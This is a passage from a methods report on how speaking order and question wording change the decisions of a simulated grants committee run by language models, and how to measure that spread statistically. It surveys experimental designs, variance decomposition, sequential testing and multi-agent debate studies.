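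Another approach is to choose orders that differ from each other as much as possible. *Space-filling foldover designs for order-of-addition experiments under Kendall tau distance criteria* (Shao, Wang and Xiao, 2026) measures the difference between two orders by their Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that appear in opposite order. For five speakers, this distance runs from 0 for identical orders to 10 for an order and its reverse.

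They compare two sets of four orders for four components. In both, every component takes each place once:

- 0123, 1230, 2301, 3012. The average distance is 3.3, and 0 comes before 1 in three of the four orders.
- 0123, 1302, 2031, 3210. The average distance is 4, and every pair splits two to two.

The second set consists of two orders and their reverses. Shao and colleagues' search method builds its sets from such mirror pairs and looks for sets in which even the closest orders are far apart and the distances don't vary too much. Mirror pairs are useful for a committee because whoever opens one discussion closes the other.

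With eight to ten components, their sets kept the closest orders further apart than random sampling did. But when they used the sets to train a model that predicts the cost of travel routes, its error was only about 2% lower than with random orders. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) also looks for well-spaced orders, for use in a method of dividing credit among contributors. It notes that error bounds based on how evenly a sample covers the possible orders also apply to other uses.

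Spacing the orders far apart helps most when similar orders lead to similar outcomes. That may not be true of simulated discussions, since Shimao and colleagues got different decisions by changing only the formatting. If swapping the last two speakers can change the decision as easily as reversing the whole order, spacing the orders has no benefit.

### Who speaks and what they argue

The figure of 8,640 assumes that the agent can vary speakers and arguments separately, but members often bring their own arguments. When the treasurer opens, her worry about groups that fold within a year comes first. Suppose three other members each bring one argument: the clubs' ten years of work, the hall that the theatre may lose, and the risk that other applicants will want exceptions. If the fifth member brings none, the order of the speakers largely determines the order of the arguments, and 120 × 3 =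 360 combinations remain.

If the committee tends to refuse when the treasurer opens, the agent can't tell whether the others defer to her or find her argument convincing. It could find out by running all four combinations of opening speaker (the treasurer or the secretary) and opening topic (the worry about folding or the hall). If the committee tends to refuse when the worry comes up first, no matter who raises it, the argument matters more than the speaker. If it tends to refuse when the treasurer opens, even when she starts with the hall, the speaker matters more.

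This requires the software to prompt the secretary to raise a worry she may not have, so her persona is no longer quite accurate. A less intrusive method is to give every member a briefing with all four arguments, and vary the order of the arguments and the order of the speakers independently. But the real committee may not get a briefing, and members who have already read every argument may care less about which one they hear first.

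The agent usually doesn't need to separate the treasurer from her worry when it only has to decide whether to consult the committee. The real treasurer will bring that worry to the meeting, so moving the two together matches what could happen there. Separating them is more useful if the committee wants to change its procedure. Asking the treasurer to speak later would help if members defer to her, but not if the same argument would also win when someone else raised it first.

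### Shuffling a text or rerunning the discussion

The agent can vary the order with fewer model calls by reordering fixed statements instead of rerunning the discussion. It asks each of the five personas for one opening statement, puts the statements in different orders, and has every persona read each ordering and vote. Testing 12 orders this way takes 65 calls, compared with 240 for 12 live discussions. Because the wording stays the same, any change in the votes comes from the order of the statements or from randomness in the voting.

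In a live discussion, moving the treasurer to the front means the secretary answers her instead of the chair, the next member answers the secretary, and by the second round the original and reordered transcripts may have few sentences in common. This makes the effect of order harder to isolate, but order works the same way in a real meeting. A member might never raise the clubs' ten years of work because the others have already moved on, and shuffling a finished text can't reproduce that. The agent also can't shuffle replies, since "I agree with the treasurer, but..." makes no sense before the treasurer has spoken.

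The pairwise model is also harder to justify for live discussion, because what the third speaker says may depend on both earlier speakers and on which of them went first. Lin and Peng discuss an extension that adds terms for every group of three speakers. With five speakers, it has 31 parameters, so estimating them requires at least 31 different orders.

The shuffled text is a reasonable first test. If the votes vary widely, the agent already has some reason to distrust its prediction, but it still has to run live discussions if the votes stay about the same.

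### Rewording the question and changing the default

Changes to the question differ in how much they leave the same:

| What changes | Example | What a different decision suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Layout or synonyms | "Do we approve this grant?" or "Do we award this grant?" | Probably a quirk of the language model |
| Emphasis | "Should we make an exception for this theatre?" or "Should these clubs lose their eligibility because they merged?" | Members may hold principles that conflict in this case |
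| Default | "Refuse unless three members want to fund" or "Fund unless three members object" | The default attracts votes, or someone abstained |
| Options | Fund or refuse, or a choice that also includes half the grant | Little about path sensitivity, because the committee is deciding something else |

A real committee would hardly change its mind because of a synonym or a line break. If the simulated committee does, we learn little about the real group, but the prediction is still unreliable. The agent should therefore record changes in synonyms or formatting separately from changes in emphasis, which could affect real members too.

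Changing a question's emphasis can also change what the answer means. "Should we make an exception?" presupposes that the theatre breaks the two-year rule. A member who thinks the clubs' earlier years count could want to fund the theatre and still answer no, because no exception is needed. The agent should therefore ask for a decision to fund or refuse under every wording, rather than compare yeses and noes.

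The two default wordings can also lead to different decisions when someone abstains. If the other four split two to two, the grant is refused under the first wording and approved under the second, without anyone changing their mind. This difference comes from the voting rule, not from how members respond to the framing. To measure how the default affects members' votes, the agent has to make every simulated member vote, or compare the votes instead of the decisions.

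### Orders that the real committee could follow

The examples so far have assumed that any member could speak first. If the real chair always opens, only 24 of the 120 orders can occur. The treasurer in the anchoring example would then never speak first, so the grant would never fall below £1,742 and the theatre would always keep its hall. An agent that reran all 120 orders would find that the theatre loses its hall in a fifth of them, and might bother the committee about an outcome that can't happen.

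Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and designs for constrained order-of-addition experiments*, worked out how to choose orders under such restrictions. Their case study was a quiz with six questions in two groups, one of which always came before the other. One question was about a detail in another question's picture, so it had to come after that question. This left 24 of the 720 possible orders. If a pair always appears in the same order, its effect can't be separated from the constant b₀, so Chen and colleagues dropped such pairs from the model. They proved that using every feasible order once is optimal for restrictions of this kind, and found smaller sets of orders that do just as well.

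If a committee's chair always speaks first, the order within the four pairs that include the chair is fixed, which leaves six pairs to study. Twelve orders of the other four members are then enough to estimate those six effects as well as all 24 would. *Graphical methods for Order-of-Addition experiments* (Rios and Lin, 2025) covers other rules about who must come before whom. For such cases, Voelkel advises crossing out the impossible orders and searching for a balanced set among the rest.

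Real speaking orders are less fixed than this. The chair may miss a meeting, or the minutes may show that the treasurer speaks second eight times out of ten. To predict the next meeting, the agent should give common orders more weight than rare ones. It might also run a few orders that never occur, to see whether the decision depends on the chair speaking first, but it should leave those runs out of the spread it uses to decide whether to consult the committee.

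### Twelve discussions for the theatre

If the chair always opens and each member brings their own argument, the 8,640 combinations shrink to 72, with 24 speaking orders for each of three wordings. The agent could run all 72 or a balanced selection that varies order and wording together. *A deliberation experiment*, a software example in which three simulated colleagues discuss a four-day week, repeats each condition five times and suggests framing as a second variable.

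The agent must choose carefully which orders to run with each wording. Lin (2025), in *Efficient and Robust Block Designs for Order-of-Addition Experiments*, shows two ways to split the six orders of three components into two blocks. In one, the third component never comes first in the first block and never comes last in the second. If the blocks were two wordings and the components were three speakers, an apparent effect of the wording could come from the third speaker's position. In the other split, every component takes each position once in each block.

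Peng and colleagues give a set of 12 orders for four components that divides into three such blocks, which is just what the grants agent needs. Call the secretary S, the treasurer T and the other two members U and V:

| Wording | Speakers after the chair |
|---|---|
| "Should we make an exception for this theatre?" | STUV, TSVU, VUST, UVTS |
| "Does this theatre meet the two-year rule?" | SUTV, USVT, VTSU, TVUS |
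| "Should these clubs lose their eligibility because they merged?" | SVTU, VSUT, UTSV, TUVS |

Under each wording, every member takes each place once, and in every pair each member speaks before the other in two of the four orders. A difference between the wordings therefore can't come from one member speaking earlier under one of them. Voelkel gives a similar plan for five speakers when any of them may open, using 24 orders split into eight for each wording.

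These plans work best if the wording has roughly the same effect in every order, which may not be the case. For example, the word "exception" might matter only when the treasurer speaks right after the chair and picks it up. That happens in only one of the 12 discussions, TSVU, and one discussion isn't enough to detect such a pattern. To look for it, the agent would have to run all 72 combinations, preferably more than once.

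## Measuring the spread and separating order effects from random variation

Suppose the agent has simulated the theatre discussion 20 times, and 12 runs ended in funding and eight in refusal. There are several ways to express that spread as a number. For a plain yes-or-no decision it hardly matters which one the agent picks, because they all rank sets of runs in the same way. They start to differ when it also records the reasons for a refusal:

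| Measure | 19 fund, 1 refuses | 12 fund, 8 refuse | 12 fund, 4 refuse over the budget, 4 refuse over the theatre's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest outcome | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.29 | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Chance that two runs disagree | 0.095 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Variance (fund = 1, refuse = 0) | 0.048 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The share of runs that reach the most common outcome is the easiest measure to explain to a committee, and the fragility score of Shimao and colleagues is one minus this share. The share ignores how the remaining runs divide, and it tends to be too high in small samples because one outcome nearly always leads by chance. If two outcomes are equally likely, the more common one takes 59% of 20 runs on average, so a split of 11 to nine is no evidence that the simulation favors either outcome.

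Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each outcome. It is 0 when all runs agree, 1 bit for an even split between two outcomes and 1.58 bits for an even split between three. It suits decisions with many possible outcomes, but small samples bias it downward. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) approximates this bias as (r − 1)/2n nats for r outcomes and n runs, where one nat is 1.44 bits. With 20 runs, that is about 0.07 bits for three outcomes and 0.3 bits for ten. Corrections exist, but according to *SENECA* (2026), no entropy estimator is unbiased in general.

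The chance that two runs disagree is 1 − Σ p², and the agent can estimate it without bias by counting the pairs of runs that disagree. In the 12–8 split, 96 of the 190 pairs disagree, or 0.505. The table has 0.48 because that figure comes from using the observed shares in the formula as if they were exact. The chance of disagreement is probably the best general-purpose measure for the grants agent, since it handles any number of outcomes and is easy to interpret.

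Variance is p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no outcome, which is half the chance of disagreement, and it can also be used for amounts of money. In the anchoring example, the grant has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of £176 across the treasurer's five possible places. The agent can't tell from this whether the theatre keeps its hall, so it should also count the runs in which the grant falls below £1,700.

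If members rank a full grant, half a grant and no grant, the agent can average the Kendall tau distance over all pairs of runs. Swapping the top two options then counts as a difference of one, and reversing the whole ranking counts as three. Shimao and colleagues did something similar with numerical preferences, averaging the distance between the committees' mean preferences over pairs of runs in each round. Such a measure can detect runs drifting apart before any decision changes. In one of their scenarios, where the inputs were identical and the agents had assigned roles, the distance grew by about 5.6% per round.

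### Decisions written as text

When the simulated committee writes its decision in its own words, the agent has to count "award the grant in full" and "fund the theatre as requested" as the same outcome. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) set out semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before calculating the entropy. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), an answer joins a group if a language model judges that it and the group's representative answer imply each other. Otherwise it starts a new group. This should keep "fund the theatre" apart from "fund the theatre if it sends a new budget", because the conditional decision doesn't imply the unconditional one. But some runs in that work cut each pair of answers to 100 tokens (word pieces), and a similar cut could remove a condition at the end of a long decision.

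*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) allows "same meaning" to be defined to suit the purpose. For example, two answers can count as the same if a language model gives them the same score on a set question. The agent could ask how much money the theatre gets and on what conditions, and ignore differences in tone. It could also avoid most of the problem by having members choose from a fixed list, so that only their reasons need grouping by meaning.

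*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that semantic entropy, like ordinary entropy, comes out too low at the small sample sizes used in practice. It also found that estimates of the number of different meanings detected wrong answers better than many more complex measures, so the number of different decisions the runs produced is worth reporting.

### Two sources of the same spread

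None of these numbers is a measure of path sensitivity yet, because rerun noise contributes to all of them. Suppose the agent uses 12 orders with ten reruns each, and the secretary speaks before the treasurer in six of the orders. The law of total variance states that

total variance = between-order variance + average within-order variance,

or Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | order]) + E[Var(Y | order)], where Y is 1 if a run ends in funding and 0 if not. The between-order part is the variance of the orders' average outcomes. The within-order part is rerun noise.

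Here are two simulated committees with the same overall result:

| | Order matters | Order doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding when the secretary speaks before the treasurer | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of funding when the treasurer speaks before the secretary | 30% | 60% |
| Overall chance of funding | 60% | 60% |
| Total variance | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Between-order variance | 0.09 | 0 |
| Average within-order variance | 0.15 | 0.24 |
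| Share of variance due to order | 37.5% | 0% |

Where order matters, the chance of funding is 0.9 for six orders and 0.3 for the other six. Each is 0.3 away from the overall chance of 0.6, so the between-order variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The within-order variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first six orders and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the others, which averages 0.15. Order therefore explains 0.09/(0.09 + 0.15) = 37.5% of the total variance.

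The likely decision reverses depending on who speaks first, even though order explains only 37.5% of the variance. A yes-or-no outcome varies between runs even when its probability is fairly high, so order could explain all of the variance only if each order gave the same result on every run. The agent should therefore report the 90% and the 30% along with the 37.5%.

The split can also be expressed as disagreement between runs. Two runs of the same order disagree 30% of the time, while two runs whose orders are drawn separately disagree 48% of the time. The 18-point difference is due to order, and 18/48 is again 37.5%. Disagreement rates also work for decisions with more than two outcomes. For rankings, the agent can compare the average distance between runs of the same order with that between runs of different orders.

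Researchers who test language models apply the same law to test questions instead of speaking orders. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the between-question share of the variance, known as the intraclass correlation. It follows a convention that calls values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good, because a reliable model should give the same result each time it is asked the same question. Those labels would mislead the grants agent, because a high share here means that the speaking order controls the decision.

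The share of variance due to noise differs a lot between tasks, and even between measures of the same task, so the agent can't use a noise figure from someone else's experiment. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same model accounted for about 11% of the variance in the originality of answers, but 34% of the variance in the number of ideas they contained. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and only 4% in the number of ideas.

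### Noise that looks like an order effect

The agent has to estimate the true chances of 90% and 30% from only ten runs per order. Even if the order has no effect, one order might give eight approvals and another four. The noise variance of an average over m reruns is the within-order variance divided by m, so with ten reruns, noise adds about 0.15/10 = 0.015 to the observed between-order variance. For the committee whose order doesn't matter, noise adds about 0.024, so the agent would attribute roughly a tenth of the spread to order when the true share is zero.

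*CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system of several AI agents that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases, shows how random variation can be mistaken for a real effect. Its developers removed agents that run after the diagnosis and so can't affect it. The system's accuracy on 624 patients still changed by as much as 2.4 percentage points, because each rerun called the randomised diagnosing agent again. Someone who didn't know how the system worked could have concluded that one of the removed agents had been lowering its accuracy.

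*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested how rewording and typos affect models' answers and attributed up to half of the variance to these changes. It ran each version once and so couldn't separate out random variation, which is why it describes its estimate as an upper bound.

With repeated runs, the correction is simple. Suppose the agent gets these numbers of approvals out of ten:

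- Secretary before treasurer: 10, 9, 8, 9, 10, 8
- Treasurer before secretary: 3, 5, 2, 1, 4, 3

The variance of the 12 observed shares is 0.102 and the average within-order variance is 0.138, so before correction, order accounts for 42% of the total variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a correction that subtracts the observed within-order variance divided by m − 1. Subtracting 0.138/9 = 0.015 leaves a between-order variance of 0.086, or 36% of the total, and the 0.015 is counted as rerun noise instead. If the result is negative, as it often will be when order has no effect, the agent can treat it as zero.

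Adding more orders doesn't remove this bias, because every order's average contains the same amount of noise. Wang compared pairs of models on 500 maths problems with five answers per problem. Without the correction, his estimate of between-problem variance was off by about 70%, even when he resampled up to 2,000 problems.

### Testing whether the difference is real

A permutation test checks whether chance alone could produce a between-order variance of 0.102. The agent shuffles its 120 outcomes among the 12 orders, recalculates the variance, and repeats this several thousand times. If order doesn't matter, the real arrangement should look like any of the shuffled ones. In this example, the shuffled values average about 0.022, and only about 5% exceed 0.04. A value of 0.102 would come up less than once in 100,000 shuffles.

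To estimate how large the effect is, which the test doesn't measure, the agent can use a bootstrap. It draws ten runs with replacement from each order's ten, recalculates the between-order variance, and repeats this many times. Redrawing the runs adds noise a second time, so the agent has to subtract the noise correction twice from each result. The middle 95% of the results form an interval, which would be roughly 0.04 to 0.13 for these data. Order therefore explains between a sixth and just over half of the variance, a wide range for 120 discussions and 2,400 model calls. If the agent drew the 12 orders at random and wants to generalise to all possible orders, it should resample the orders too, which will usually widen the interval.

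A specific comparison is more precise. The 60 runs with the secretary first gave 54 approvals and the 60 with the treasurer first gave 18, a difference of 60 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 46 to 74. But if the agent picked this pair because it had the largest difference of all the pairs of speakers, chance alone is more likely to produce a difference that large. The agent should then record the largest difference among all pairs in each shuffle and compare its own result with those.

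Five reruns may be too few to separate smaller effects from random variation. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) ran each statement five times to measure how knowing the other agents' identities changed an agent's scores. None of the differences reached two standard errors, so the results could only suggest a direction and a rough size.

### Order and wording together

When the agent also varies the wording, it can divide the variance further. Suppose the word "exception" lowers support for the theatre, but only when the treasurer speaks before the secretary:

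| Chance of funding | "Does this theatre meet the two-year rule?" | "Should we make an exception for this theatre?" |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary before treasurer | 90% | 90% |
| Treasurer before secretary | 50% | 10% |

The averages for the two orders are still 90% and 30%, so order contributes 0.09 as before. The averages for the two wordings are 70% and 50%, each 0.1 from the overall 60%, so wording contributes 0.01. The variance between the four cells is 0.11, which is 0.01 more than the sum of these two contributions. The extra 0.01 is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the wording depends on the order. The remaining 0.13 of the total variance of 0.24 is rerun noise.

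Sobol indices express these contributions as shares of the variance. *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators* (Kouye and Mazo, 2022) describes how to use them for simulators whose output is partly random. One approach averages out the noise first, so that the shares refer to the variance of 0.11 between cells. A factor's Sobol index is the share it contributes on its own, which is 82% for order and 9% for wording. Its total index also includes its interactions with other factors, and is 91% for order and 18% for wording. An agent that looked only at the 9% would underestimate the effect of the wording, which cuts the chance of funding from 50% to 10% when the treasurer goes first.

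An interaction can even make a factor appear to have no effect, as when a wording helps the theatre in one order and hurts it equally in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a milder case from 432 configurations of AI agents on scientific tasks, each run five times per task. A larger budget raised the scores of agents built on a large model but lowered those of agents built on small and medium ones. About 54% of the variance in that experiment was run-to-run noise.

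Noise inflates the share of the total variance that the agent attributes to order, but it shrinks Sobol indices, which here measure the share of the between-order variance that the agent can attribute to any one cause. In the original example, whether the secretary speaks before the treasurer explains all of the between-order variance, so the correct index is 100%. By Kouye and Mazo's formula, the uncorrected index would be about 86% with ten reruns per order and 55% with two.

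These shares add up to the total only if the agent varies order and wording independently, as in a balanced plan. If the numbers of runs are unequal or there are many factors, the agent can fit a statistical model instead. In a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use generalised linear mixed models for AI tests. These models can estimate the variance from each source and handle yes-or-no outcomes.

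### More orders or more reruns?

How the agent should divide 120 runs among orders depends on what it wants to estimate. To estimate the overall chance of funding, it should run many orders a few times each. If it draws 12 orders at random from a large set and runs each ten times, the variance of its estimate is 0.09/12 + 0.15/120, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If it draws a new order for every run, the standard error is 4.5 points. Runs of the same order tend to have similar outcomes, so the 120 runs in the 12-order design give only about as much precision as 27 independent runs.

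Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for test questions. In their example, 100 questions with four trials each give a 68% lower standard error than ten questions with 40 trials each. A balanced set of orders reduces the problem, though. If order matters only in whether the secretary speaks before the treasurer, and she does so in exactly half of the 12 orders, the first term disappears and the standard error is about 3.5 points.

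Separating order effects from noise requires at least two runs per order, and more reruns improve the noise estimate for each order. Kouye and Mazo cite a result for related estimators in which the number of reruns should grow with the cube root of the total number of runs. For 120 runs, that suggests running 24 orders about five times each. This is a rough guide because the result only describes how the numbers should grow, but 24 is also the number of possible orders for a five-member committee whose chair always speaks first.

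A small pilot can show where extra runs would help. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates the variance from each source in a pilot and then predicts the precision of other designs. In a safety test that used AI models as judges, the choice of judge mattered far more than the wording of the prompt. Using three judges and three prompts took nine times as many judge calls and lowered the standard error by 49%. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times took 120 times as many calls as the original design, for only another 5% reduction. If most of the variance in the grants agent's pilot comes from order, the extra runs should likewise use new orders.

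### How many runs can tell 95% from 80%?

Suppose the agent is willing to act if 95% of possible runs would end in funding, but not if only 80% would. It runs the simulation 20 times and acts if at least 19 runs end in funding. If the true share is 80%, the agent passes this test by chance about 7% of the time. If the true share is 95%, it fails 26% of the time and consults the committee unnecessarily.

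To bring both error rates down to 5%, the agent needs 50 runs and should accept at most five refusals. If error rates of 10% are acceptable, it needs 32 runs and can accept up to three. NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives the usual approximation, which gives 46 runs instead of 50. NIST advises against such approximations when, at the proportion being tested, either outcome is expected fewer than five times. At a 95% funding rate, 46 runs would produce only about two refusals, so the exact calculation is safer.

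Even if every run reaches the same outcome, other outcomes may still be possible. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule of three to decide when to stop collecting conversations. Under this rule, if n runs produce no new outcome, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3/n of future runs would produce one. After 20 approvals in a row, up to 15% of future runs could still end in refusal. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 60 approvals in a row.

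All these figures assume independent runs, each with an order drawn separately from those that could occur at the real meeting. Fifty reruns of one order would show only how the committee decides in that order. Running all 24 orders twice is a good compromise because it gives 48 runs, close to the required 50, and makes it possible to roughly separate order effects from noise.

### Stopping early

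The agent often won't need all 50 runs, but it can't simply stop when the results seem clear. Suppose it plans 20 runs and requires 19 approvals to fund the theatre, but also stops and funds it if the first ten runs all end in approval. If the true share of approvals is 80%, this early stop raises the chance of wrongly funding the theatre from 7% to nearly 14%.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, accounts for checking the results repeatedly. After each run, the agent updates a score that compares how well the results fit two possible approval rates. To tell 95% from 80% with error rates of about 5%, it adds 0.172, which is ln(0.95/0.80), for each approval and subtracts 1.386, which is ln(0.20/0.05), for each refusal. It stops and accepts 95% if the score reaches 2.94, or 80% if the score falls to −2.94.

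Eighteen approvals in a row are enough. One refusal raises the number of runs needed to 27, and two raise it to 36. Three refusals in the first ten runs end the test with the opposite conclusion. If the true share is either 95% or 80%, the test needs between 20 and 30 runs on average. It takes longer when the share lies in between, so the agent should set a maximum in advance and consult the committee if it reaches that maximum without a result.

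*ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applied Wald's test to language models that answer the same question repeatedly. On a set of competition maths problems, one model kept its accuracy of 90% while generating 85% less text than with the usual 40 answers. The test only determines whether the leading answer is more common than the runner-up, which makes sense for maths, where the most common answer is usually the best guess. It is too weak for the grants agent, because a committee that funds the theatre in 60% of runs has a clear leading answer, but its decisions are still badly split.

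*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to answers grouped by meaning. It uses the first four answers only to form groups, and then stops only when the leading group has a strict majority. *BARS* (2026) adds the option of refusing to answer when the runs are too divided, which is closer to what the grants agent needs. However, its formal guarantee covers a cautious version of the method, and its experiments with language models used a faster version that lacks the guarantee.

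An agent that stops early also has to mix its orders from the start. If it began with the orders in which the secretary speaks before the treasurer, where 90% of runs end in funding, it would have a 15% chance of seeing 18 approvals in a row and stopping before it had tried any order in which the treasurer speaks first.

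## Experiments that change order and wording in deliberations between language models

The anchoring models described earlier predict that the first speaker pulls a group towards their own view. The simulated members in those models follow simple numerical rules, so they can't show whether language models behave the same way. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by running the same discussion in different orders. Most found that order matters, but the size of the effect varies a lot with the model, the task and the discussion format. In one experiment, the later speakers did better.

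### The same three models in mirrored order

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three models debate multiple-choice questions. Two were copies of a weaker model and the third was a stronger one, which spoke either first or last. The models took turns for four rounds, each seeing all earlier turns, and the majority final answer became the group's answer. The researchers tried ten pairings of weaker and stronger models on 798 questions from four standard tests.

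They also gave each model every question on its own, to see who would have answered what without the debate. They then looked at the questions where the strong and weak models disagreed when alone and the group ended up with one of those two answers, which was about 45% of the total. The strong model's answer prevailed this often:

| Test | Strong model first | Strong model last |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from many fields (MMLU-Pro) | 82% | 63% |
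| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75% | 54% |
| Graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines (SuperGPQA) | 81% | 45% |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA-RAT) | 81% | 73% |
| Average | 79.8% | 58.8% |

Speaking first helped the strong model in all 40 combinations of pairing and test, by 0.1 to 58.5 percentage points. On SuperGPQA, the order changed which side was more likely to win. The effect was smallest for algebra, perhaps because a later speaker can check the working. Nobody can check in the same way whether a youth theatre deserves an exception, so order may matter more for the grants committee than for algebra.

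One debate was about how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. On its own, the strong model correctly answered that they use the diameter of the shaft. When it spoke after two weak models that had both chosen the thickness of the key, it gave their wrong answer, and all three kept that answer to the end. Someone reading the transcript would see three models agreeing from the start and have no reason to suspect that the order mattered.

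The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of speaking first from that of being outnumbered. When the strong model spoke last, it always followed two copies of the same weaker model, and Xu and colleagues didn't test it in the middle. The grants agent can partly separate these effects by using a set of orders that puts each member in every position.

Order had a much smaller effect on accuracy. The groups answered 68.8% of all questions correctly with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last. The models often agreed anyway, and the weaker ones were sometimes right when they disagreed with the strong one. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could conclude that order hardly matters, even though it changed the answers to many questions.

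A difference of 21 percentage points is hard to detect in a single case. If the theatre's chance of funding were 80% in one order and 59% in another, the agent would need about 72 runs of each order for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Order would explain only about 5% of the variance in outcomes. However, an average difference of 21 points can also come from a mixture of questions, if order completely determines the outcome of some and has no effect on the rest. For the questions where order determines the outcome, a few runs of each order are enough to detect the effect.

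Xu and colleagues also tried to help the strong model when it spoke last by instructing it to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong evidence. Its share of wins rose from 58.8% to 68.4%. Instructions to accommodate the others and favour compromise lowered it to 47.8%. The difference between the two results is about as large as the difference between speaking first and last. With one pairing, they also simply told the model to have high or low agreeableness, which made a difference of only about four points.

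The grants agent should therefore be careful with personas that describe how members behave in an argument. Describing the secretary as someone who usually goes along with her colleagues could affect the decision as much as her place in the order does. The agent should include such a description only if the minutes support it.

### Going first against an equal opponent

The advantage of speaking first was about 0.4 points smaller for each additional percentage point by which the strong model's accuracy alone exceeded that of the weak models. The average gap in accuracy was 21 points, so extending the trend to models of equal ability gives an advantage of about 29 points. This is a rough extrapolation, but it is relevant to the grants simulation, in which a single model can play all five members.

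Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, found an advantage of similar size for the opening agent in debates between two agents built on the same model. Their study, which was mainly about how rudeness affects arguments, ran up to 1,000 debates per condition on controversial topics, with each agent trying to convince the other. The opening agent won about 68% of the time with Llama 3.1, 66% with GPT-OSS, and 58% or 62% with a smaller Mistral model, depending on which side that agent argued.

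With GPT-OSS, the side in favour won 66% of debates when it opened and 34% when its opponent opened. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold connect such results to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with what others say. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to be agreed with.

In Kikuta's *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), three simulated travellers took turns proposing itineraries for a shared day trip, and the other two voted on each proposal. Kikuta ran 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict, and ran each meeting three times so that every traveller took each place in the order once. When the travellers wanted the same things, the order made no significant difference. When their wishes partly or fully conflicted, the group accepted a larger share of proposals from the second and third speakers than from the first.

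Kikuta's explanation is that later speakers can use what they have heard. A good itinerary has to suit everyone, and the first speaker doesn't yet know what the others want. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after asking the others for input. A compromise grant for the theatre, with conditions to satisfy each member, might work similarly. Still, the share of accepted proposals doesn't measure whose wishes the final plan reflects, because even a rejected proposal can shape later ones.

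Speaking order can affect how much private information participants reveal, as well as the outcome. In *CalBench* (2026), simulated participants arranged meetings without revealing more of their calendars than necessary. First speakers gave away more private information, averaging 4.71 on the benchmark's scale compared with 3.78 for later speakers. The burden of the resulting schedules didn't differ statistically significantly, at 1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for the others.

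The grants agent therefore has to measure the effect of speaking first for the kind of decision it faces, rather than assume that the first speaker always has an advantage and correct for it with a fixed formula.

### Different discussions with the same ending

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) tested every possible order of three speakers. One persona supported the Republican Party, one supported the Democratic Party, and one had no stated politics. They gave opening statements, debated for ten rounds and gave closing statements. Another language model rated each speaker's attitude in every round from 1 to 7.

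Speaking order significantly affected average attitudes in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three speakers began further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral persona had spoken first.

Like the grants agent's own test, this experiment keeps the members and topic fixed, runs every order and compares the differences between orders with the variation within each order. It also shows why the agent should measure the spread in final decisions, since transcripts or first-round votes could show a large order effect that disappears by the end. However, these debates didn't end in a group decision, so they can't show whether a vote would have had the same result in every order.

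The agreement at the end may also reflect the model more than the debate. Across Bandaru and colleagues' experiments, the Republican personas drifted towards the Democrats' positions. The researchers also compared debates that had an announced closing statement with debates that had an ordinary round in its place. The announcement made the Republicans move much further from their opening positions, while the neutral and Democratic personas moved back towards theirs.

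If the model defaults to the same answer whenever a discussion is about to end, every order will give the same result. The agent would then measure a small spread without learning much about the committee. It can easily check for this by recording the votes after every round. If the orders disagree until the last round and then agree, the agent should suspect that the agreement comes from the model's default answer.

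### Some models follow and others don't

How much order matters also depends on which model plays the members. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, gave 1,000 everyday dilemmas to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took the dilemmas from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing the posts on which human commenters had disagreed most. The models had to assign blame by picking one of five verdicts.

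In one format, two models answered at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT changed its first verdict in 3.1% of dilemmas when paired with Claude and 0.6% when paired with Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of dilemmas.

GPT behaved very differently in the other format, where the models answered one after another. The two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT did. When they answered simultaneously, they agreed in the first round in 66% of dilemmas. So GPT seems to have adopted Claude's verdict in many cases where it would have said something else on its own.

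The researchers combined all their results in one statistical model. It estimates how much the odds of a verdict increase if a model gave that verdict in the previous round, or if another model has just given it:

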